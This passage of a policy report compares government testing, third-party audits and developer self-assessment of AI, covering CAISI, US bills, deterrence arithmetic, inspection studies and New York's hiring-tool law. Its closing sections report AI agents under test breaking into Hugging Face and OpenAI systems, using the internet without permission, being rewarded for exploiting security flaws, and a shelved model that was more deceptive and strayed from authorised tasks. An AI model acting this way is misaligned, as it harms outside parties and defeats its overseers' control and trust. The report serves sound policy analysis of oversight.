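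### How governments test models now

The US government already tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier partnerships. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) describes what they allow:

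1. The developer gives CAISI access to a model before its public release. It may reduce or remove the safeguards, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who got around them.
2. CAISI's staff test the model for risks to national security. Specialists from other agencies may join in, and they can work in classified environments.
3. The testers tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to change.
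4. CAISI may assess the model again after release.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, also tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Brundage and colleagues found that both institutes had identified faults that developers then corrected. These tests show that officials can do useful technical work, but so far only with companies that agreed to take part.

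The White House extended this approach with an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created a voluntary pre-release review for "covered frontier models". Trump had revoked President Biden's order, which imposed compulsory duties on developers, on his first day back in office in January 2025. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the policy as "a full circle", although the review is now voluntary.

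Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August and briefed large developers on it, but did not say whether they would publish it. Semafor noted that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms. On 9 September, a week before the letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking Trump to release the framework. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could disadvantage small and open-source developers and help those companies influence their own regulator. The signatories came from different political sides and included the free-market R Street Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen.

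### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would give the federal government much stronger powers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests the model | Distinctive power |
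|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

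Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would have officials do the testing themselves. The MONITOR Act combines third-party auditing with state approval. Private bodies would supply the test results and officials would decide whether a developer may release a model, so officials would need enough expertise to recognise a poor audit. Hashim and colleagues consider this approval requirement close to the administration's current practice, which suggests that developers may find the "voluntary" review hard to refuse.

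The SAFE AI Act would also apply before a company uses a model internally. This matters because a developer may use its most capable model for months before selling it, and some of the incidents in the summer of 2026 began in test environments. CAISI could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research by requiring companies to keep a specified level of human oversight.

As of 4 December 2026, none of the three was law, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte, was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.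 Democrats will then control Congress, which should improve the chances of passage, but Trump could veto a bill and has said that AI companies should police themselves.

### Why use state examiners?

Governments know things that private auditors do not. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an examiner has to know which steps are difficult and which published instructions would fail. Much of that knowledge is secret. A government also has intelligence about what foreign hackers can already do, and secure computers on which to test a dangerous model. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that these advantages favour evaluation by the government, but adds that agencies would first need security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form.

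State examiners also have no client to lose, and their salaries do not depend on the result. They can still come to depend on the companies in other ways. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework under which CAISI would develop some of its test methods with the companies it was testing. The companies could then influence what counts as passing for risks that have no agreed measure, such as loss of control.

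Democratic accountability is a further reason for the state to examine models. A company and its auditor arguably should not decide whether to release a model that could endanger millions of people. OpenAI accepts in its own proposal that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. Voters can remove a government that makes such decisions badly, but only if they can find out how it made them, and leaving the testing framework unpublished makes that harder.

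There are only about five frontier developers, and Khan suggests that a government testing service for them could be faster to set up, and more independent, than a new profession of private assessors. At least for frontier models, this weakens one argument for private audits, that they make up for a shortage of officials. State testing would not work for hiring software, which has far more providers.

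### Staff, delay, politics and blame

A government service would still have to recruit people whom AI companies can pay much more. Khan notes that the government lacks the access to models, the latest methods and the specialists that frontier testing needs, though it could acquire them. CAISI's 40 evaluations are encouraging, but they do not show that it could test every new model thoroughly if the law required it to.

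A shortage of staff would delay releases or weaken the checks. OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI to test models before release, but the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, and CAISI could not block a release in any case. Khan observes that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Without a deadline, an overworked agency might hold up a safe model for months. Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block or reverse a release if the model failed its tests, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The system would also take time to start. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

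Political pressure could distort the results in either direction. An administration eager to beat China might press its testers to approve an American model. It might also delay approval for a company it dislikes, and the present administration has had bitter disagreements with Anthropic. Published criteria, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal to a court would make both abuses harder. The president has less influence over private auditors, but could still put pressure on them through a federal agency that licenses them.

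State approval can also shift responsibility away from the developer. If officials pass a model that later helps cause an epidemic, the company can say that the government had judged it safe, and officials will have a reason to defend their decision. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX before its two crashes. The SAFE AI Act would counter this by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Developers would then have a reason to keep looking for faults after the government's examination.

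## Whether inspection and penalties can keep self-assessment honest

Penalties can keep a profit-seeking provider honest if the authority catches violations often enough. How often is enough depends on what the provider saves by breaking the rules and what it loses if caught. Experiments with taxpayers, workplaces and factories suggest that inspectors achieve most when they have good information and violators expect real consequences. The officials who enforce New York City's law on hiring software had little information for the first two years and used it poorly.

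### The deterrence condition

A short formula captures Coglianese and Lazer's comparison between the cost of a remedy and the expected penalty. Let *C* be what a provider saves by breaking a rule, for example by never testing its ranking tool on older applicants. Let *p* be the chance that an authority catches and punishes the provider, and *F* the provider's total loss if it does, including the fine, legal costs and lost sales. A provider that cares only about profit complies when:

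*C* < *p* × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *F*

The second form gives the share of violations that an authority has to punish.

In an illustrative case, breaking the rule saves a company €2 million. If a sanction costs €15 million, the ​probability that a violation is sanctioned, *p*, must exceed 13.3% for the expected loss to outweigh the saving. If a sanction costs €300 million, *p* only has to exceed 0.67%, or one violation in 150. Both losses are possible under the AI Act, the larger one as a fine on a company that takes in €10 billion a year.

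The authority can punish a violation only if it inspects the provider and recognises the violation. If it inspects one provider in five, recognises half of the violations it comes across and punishes half of those, it punishes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, of all violations. That rate is more than enough to deter the company that would lose €300 million, but too low to deter the one that would lose €15 million.

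Suppose the law also requires an independent auditor, who reports 40 of every 100 violations to the authority. The authority catches 5% of the other 60 by itself, so it learns of 43 in total. With a weaker auditor, who reports only 8 of every 100, the total is 12.6.

| Who looks for violations | Chance of a sanction | Expected loss if *F* is €15 million | Expected loss if *F* is €300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
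| The authority alone | 5% | €0.75 million | €15 million |
| The authority and a weak auditor | 12.6% | €1.89 million | €37.8 million |
| The authority and a good auditor | 43% | €6.45 million | €129 million |

An expected loss deters the provider only if it exceeds €2 million. The weak auditor more than doubles the smaller company's chance of a sanction, but the company still gains by breaking the rule. The larger company has enough reason to comply in every row. For the largest frontier developers, the case for auditors may therefore depend less on deterrence than on finding faults the company doesn't know about, unless authorities are reluctant to impose large fines.

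These totals assume that the authority punishes every violation an auditor reports and is as likely to catch violations the auditor missed as any others. If auditors and officials look in the same places, the combined chance will be lower.

Fines alone cannot always deter a very small company. If the AI Act caps a company's fine at €600,000 and the company saves €700,000 by neglecting its duties, it profits even if the authority catches every violation. The authority would also have to threaten the company's sales.

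### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the company pays the fine immediately. A provider that discounts future costs by 10% a year would value a €15 million loss five years away at about €9.3 million. The authority would then have to punish more than 21% of violations instead of 13.3%. Managers who expect to have left the company by then may discount the fine more heavily.

Reputation can make *F* larger, because customers may leave a provider that an authority has punished. This effect depends on whom the fault harms. For example, employers may keep a biased ranking tool if it saves them time, because the harm falls on the applicants it rejects.

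The formula does not describe a provider that has made an honest mistake, because such a provider isn't weighing *C* against *F*. It also does not cover harm too large for any fine. If a model helped to cause an epidemic, the damage could be many times what its developer is worth, and a company cannot lose more than it has. The authority has to find this kind of danger before it causes an accident, because a penalty afterwards cannot repair the damage.

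### Taxpayers and the income only they report

Income tax is the largest system of self-assessment in most countries, and Denmark has tested how people respond to the threat of inspection. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

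The audits found that taxpayers had concealed about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and other third parties had also reported to the authority, and roughly 40% of the income that nobody else reported. Overall evasion was still low, because third parties reported about 95% of all income.

The previous year's audits and the threatening letters both led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither changed how much third-party-reported income they declared, where they had little left to correct. The experiment therefore supports the idea behind the deterrence condition, that people cheat less when they think they are more likely to be caught.

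The Danish third parties were not auditors, so the contrast between 0.3% and 40% is not a strong argument for third-party auditing of AI. An employer reports wages for almost all its staff from its own payroll records and seldom gains by misstating them. An AI auditor gives an opinion on a company that is often its client. The closest equivalent in AI would be independent data sent straight to the authority. For example, employers could report how many applicants over forty reached the interview, or cloud computing companies could report very large training runs. The authority could then compare these reports with the provider's own assessment.

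Tax officials also have an easier task than AI officials. They can work out what a person owed, whereas nobody has yet settled how large a gap between older and younger applicants makes a ranking tool unacceptable. People who receive an audit letter also know what they have left out, while an AI provider may not know what its self-assessment missed.

### Safety inspections in California

Inspections can also improve safety directly, by getting the inspected company to correct its faults. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety regulator had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Inspectors usually visit the most dangerous workplaces, so the comparison would have been misleading without random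 selection.

Injuries fell by about 9% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of workers' compensation claims was 26% lower. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the study found no effect on employment or wages, no reduction in sales or credit ratings, and "no discernible damage" to employers' ability to stay in business. This answers the common objection that inspections harm businesses and jobs, at least for inspections of this kind.

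The study measured what happened at workplaces after an inspection. It did not test whether the possibility of inspection made other employers more careful. Self-assessment relies on that wider effect, because an authority will inspect only a fraction of providers. The Danish letters are better evidence for this effect.

A workplace safety inspector can see a missing guard on a machine and tell the employer to fit one. Bias in a ranking tool shows up only after someone has run many applications through it, so an AI inspection would need more preparation to have a similar effect.

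### Extra inspections in Gujarat

More inspections do not always improve compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, covering 960 industrial plants. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others.

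With the extra inspections, the regulator cited plants in this group more than twice as often, according to the 2014 version of the study, but it identified no more extreme polluters among them. In practice, it reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average extra inspection cost a plant only about half as much as an ordinary one. In terms of the formula, the regulator had raised the chance of catching a plant far more than the chance of punishing it.

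When the regulator could choose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be the dirtiest. These might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. Duflo and colleagues used a statistical model to simulate other ways of assigning inspections and found that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. But the regulator still knew little about how much each plant polluted, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

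California's random inspections may have worked better than Gujarat's because the Californian study compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, while inspectors already visited many plants in Gujarat regularly, so another visit added little information. Californian employers may also have found their faults cheaper to correct. Neither study can show which explanation is right.

AI authorities will find it hard to choose their targets as well as the Gujarat regulator did. Workplace regulators can use injury figures, but nobody keeps a comparable count of the applicants whom ranking tools wrongly reject. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a US federal programme that selects workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate.

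### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to regulate hiring software with little inspection. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. An employer that uses what the law calls an automated employment decision tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Although third parties do the audits, employers assess for themselves whether the law applies to them, and nobody has to approve their conclusion.

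The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can therefore use the same ranking tool and have different duties. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as a minor factor needs no audit.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.8. US officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

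Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law also leaves out age and disability. Illinois has since gone further by prohibiting the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions from 1 January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

Few employers published anything in the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if applying for jobs, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

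The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the rest were required to.

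Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted a year would cost at most $547,500. An employer whose audit shows a low impact ratio may risk more than that by publishing it, since rejected applicants could use it in a lawsuit. Its saving from breaking the law, *C*, then includes the possible cost of that lawsuit as well as the auditor's fee, so the law gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason to hide them.

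The published results are consistent with such hiding. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study, said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell short of that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that removed a report with two low ratios from its website. They could not find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

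Later research found more audits. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 after hundreds of hours of searching. These covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not measure how many companies broke it. The city kept no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced old results with new ones at the same web address. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that the tools could often fall below the four-fifths threshold, depending on the missing data.

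### Two complaints in two years

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relies mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. It received two in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists, and those who tried might not have reached the right office.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective".

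The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had an enforcement workbook for such reviews but did not use it, and did not consult the city's technology office about possible violations. It missed faults that could be found by reading public documents, without inspecting any software.

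Since then, the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask companies for interviews and demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more active agency under a new commissioner, with a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, and the department has shown it is willing to hold individuals liable. Much of its recent work concerns prices and subscriptions, so employers won't know how serious it is about hiring tools until it starts to bring cases.

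New York's experience is evidence against relying on auditors alone as much as against trusting companies. The law required an independent audit, but auditors could do nothing about employers that decided they did not need one. Self-assessment and third-party auditing both need an authority that knows which systems exist and can recognise a violation.

### The powers an enforcer needs

The experiments, New York's law and the older industries suggest that an authority needs eight things before it can rely on self-assessment. The AI Act already provides for several of them.

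| What the authority needs | What can go wrong without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A register of systems, including those whose providers claim an exception | Nobody can tell exempt companies from violators | New York's "null compliance" |
| Access to data, test results and the system itself | Officials see only what the company chose to write down | The FAA's poor understanding of MCAS |
| Unannounced and random checks | Companies escape attention if nobody complains about them | Two complaints in New York in two years |
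| Power to halt sales | Companies pay the fine and carry on | Years of letters to Peach Bottom before the regulator closed it |
| Fines scaled to the company's size | Large companies treat fines as a running cost | New York's $1,500 a day |
| Personal liability for knowingly false statements | Managers gain from an early release and leave the company to pay | Boeing's payment to settle a charge of deceiving the FAA |
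| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff know about a danger but keep quiet | The Boeing employees who knew of the 2012 simulator test |
| Skilled staff | Officials look at a fault and do not recognise it | One problem found in New York instead of 17 |

A register works best if companies cannot avoid it by interpreting the law in their own favour. The EU improves on New York by requiring providers to register even when they claim an exception for a listed use. But a provider that decides its software isn't on the list does not have to register. An authority could look for such companies by asking large employers which hiring tools they use and comparing the answers with the register.

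The Gujarat study suggests that authorities should direct most inspections at the companies they suspect. They still need some random inspections, because suspicion depends on information and applicants seldom have much to give. Random inspections also show how common violations are across the market, as the Danish audits did for tax. An authority that inspects only after complaints cannot tell whether a year with few complaints means that companies complied or that violations went unreported. Unannounced visits and purchases under a cover identity also help, because a company that expects an inspector can prepare a better version of its tool.

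The power to halt sales makes up for some of the weaknesses of fines. A halt takes effect at once, works against small companies whose maximum fine is less than they would save by not complying, and stops the harm while the case continues. But halting the sale of a sound product also does a good deal of damage, so the authority needs solid evidence and the company needs a quick way to appeal.

Personal liability should probably cover only statements that a manager knows to be false. If managers could also be punished for honest mistakes, they would have a reason to commission fewer tests and write less down, which would leave the authority with worse information. Even a narrow rule would give a manager whose bonus depends on the release date a stronger reason not to lie, because the company would no longer bear the whole penalty.

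Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection without more inspections. They are especially useful against deliberate concealment, since the engineers who ran a test know if the results are missing from the file. They cannot help with a fault that nobody at the company has noticed.

The other powers achieve little without skilled staff. If all 17 problems in New York were real violations, the department recognised about 6% of them. Even if an authority with that record inspected every provider every year and punished every violation it recognised, it would still fall short of the 13.3% needed to deter the smaller company in the example.

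## What AI developers' own assessments have shown so far

Frontier developers have assessed their own models for several years, longer than any provider has under the EU's high-risk rules, and their record is mixed. On average, sixteen AI companies could show publicly that they had done about half of what they promised the White House. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but let the tests continue. In September, OpenAI shelved a new model that had done badly in the company's own tests. Two state attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI by then, so it is unclear whether it would have shelved the model otherwise.

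### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024 the sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Breaking them carried no penalty, as with the White House Accord of 2026. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

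The average score was 53%, with Apple lowest at 13% and OpenAI highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and allow a thief to run it. They averaged 17%, and eleven scored zero. A company with good security may still score zero, because it may have good reason to keep its defences secret. The average of 92% for labelling AI-generated images and sound can also mislead, because it came partly from companies whose models produced neither.

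The scores therefore measure how much a company could show in public, which may be more or less than it actually did. Asking the companies directly helped only a little. Wang and colleagues report that *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories in 2024, and six answered. It found progress on testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information and public reporting. An auditor could help here by inspecting a company's security in confidence and reporting whether it was adequate, without revealing to thieves how it worked.

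### Published safety frameworks

Many frontier developers also publish safety frameworks like those the Illinois law requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for a full, detailed commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

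The twelve frameworks' total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice from the other frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%. Hardly any of the frameworks described how the company would look for kinds of risk not yet identified, and seven gave internal auditors no role.

Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | Score on White House commitments | Score for safety framework |
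|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (framework by Google DeepMind) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead on both measures. The framework scores are much lower because Stelling and colleagues used a deliberately demanding benchmark from industries that had decades to develop their methods. The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of the AI company G42, which came third of the twelve.

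Some companies defend their omissions. Cohere leaves the risk of AI acting autonomously out of its framework because, it says, research into how likely this is remains immature. This is a reasonable scientific position, but it also saves the company the cost of testing for the risk.

A good framework does not guarantee good conduct. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually contains them. A draft of the framework had set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and the final version omitted the limits. Outsiders noticed the missing model card without an auditor's help. But an auditor who checked xAI only against its own framework would have had no reason to object once the company had dropped the limits. To prevent this, an authority would have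 to set the limits itself or require companies to justify weakening them.

### California makes the frameworks binding

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. These developers have a model trained on more than 10²⁶ computing operations and annual revenue above $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Illinois later adopted the same thresholds. Developers may not make misleading statements about their compliance. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

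According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, the state trusts companies under the law to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies check what they say. This is the closest American equivalent to the EU's arrangement for general-purpose models.

California has limited means of checking developers' compliance. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required a yearly third-party audit of whether each developer was following its own safety protocols. The final law does not require one. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance", so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.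 Developers must send the state confidential quarterly reports on the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a developer could understate those risks if no outsider can check the report. The paper still considers the incentive to mislead to be weak, because a false report leaves a written record that regulators can use later.

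The penalty is also small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, while the smallest developer with these duties takes in about $1.4 million a day. A single fine would not deter a company if breaking its framework let it release a profitable model a week earlier, though several violations could cost more and a public finding would damage its reputation.

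California's AI safety law may not have required much change from the companies it covered. Before it took effect, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said they were "basically already doing these things", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025).

### The first alleged violation

Within weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have implemented them.

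OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. But OpenAI had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said he did not find the wording ambiguous.

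OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and decided whether its model met the condition. An auditor might have disagreed with the interpretation or the decision, but a yearly audit could easily have come months after the release. The attorney general could have settled the matter publicly, but his office would not say whether it was investigating. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that the law did not make clear what counts as violating a framework. Each unresolved dispute like this gives companies a reason to keep the wording vague.

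### Warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face came from AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own. OpenAI was testing their ability to find security flaws, with the usual safeguards switched off. The main events are known from OpenAI's technical report, which Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, summarises, and from Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*:

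- **Late May 2026.** An internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- **July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced the attack, without knowing which model was behind it.
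- **19 July.** Agents began a break-in to OpenAI's own systems and eventually gained an administrator's powers over part of them.
- **21 July.** OpenAI said that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI's monitoring detected warning signs, but people then misjudged what they meant and whether they justified stopping a test. OpenAI admits in its report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Although OpenAI had this information, the attack became public because the victim noticed it. This weakens the argument that providers should assess their own systems because they know them best.

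An annual audit would probably not have helped, since less than three weeks passed between the alert in June and Hugging Face's announcement. An auditor with continuous access to OpenAI's logs might have recognised the danger, but only somebody with the power to stop the test could have prevented the attack. A regulator could have had that power if the law had required OpenAI to report the first unauthorised use of the internet in May. It would also have needed staff who could recognise within days that the incident was serious, which OpenAI's own specialists had not done.

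Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *The New York Times* saw the messages, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries its report. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no safeguards.

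OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also acknowledged that its safety work had to improve faster, according to 杨's (Yang, 2026) Chinese summary of the *Times* article. The emails show commercial pressure affecting a safety decision, as critics of self-assessment had predicted, but they do not prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. OpenAI employees told their executives about the danger and it made no difference, whereas Boeing employees who knew about the danger there seem not to have told the regulator.

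An auditor who interviewed staff might have heard about these concerns and taken them to the board. A regulator could have given the employees another place to report them. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during tests before release, and Google has disclosed a similar incident. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng, 2026), summarising the *Times*, says the companies did not know about the break-ins at the time. Weak monitoring therefore seems to have been common among frontier developers. The companies deserve credit for disclosing the incidents, but the problem became public only after an attack on an outsider.

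### California's investigation and lawsuit

SB 53 played little part in what followed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident. The law was designed around catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It therefore gave officials no right to early notice of a failure that physically harmed nobody, even though such failures are the best warning they are likely to get.

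OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its statement said lawmakers should amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company may have changed its mind about regulation, or it may have wanted to influence rules it now expected anyway.

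California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in August 2026. In late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general had sent one in August.

In mid-November Bonta sued. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, failing to follow its own internal policies, and testing models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. Its heading cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. It also seeks a court order that could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which might matter more to the company than fines. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

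The dispute shows both the value and the limits of an authority's powers. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An outsider without legal powers would have struggled to get that number. But OpenAI also allegedly answered the subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If this is true, the state had obtained little detail after several weeks of using its right to demand information, and had to go to court. An auditor with contractual access might have seen the incident records sooner, but would have had less power than the state if the company refused.

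### Pauses in training and a shelved model

OpenAI has also stopped work because of what it found. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026). By the company's own account, its training had sometimes rewarded agents that completed a task by exploiting a security flaw, and this may have encouraged the behaviour behind the attack. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this without OpenAI's records, which supports the view that a provider should do much of the checking.

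On 20 September, OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Work resumed eleven days later, on 1 October, with no live internet access during frontier training, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In May and June, similar warning signs had not led OpenAI to stop its tests.

OpenAI also gave up a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* found that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This was an expensive decision for a company in close competition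 with Anthropic and Google, and it is the best recent evidence that a developer's own assessment can stop a planned release.

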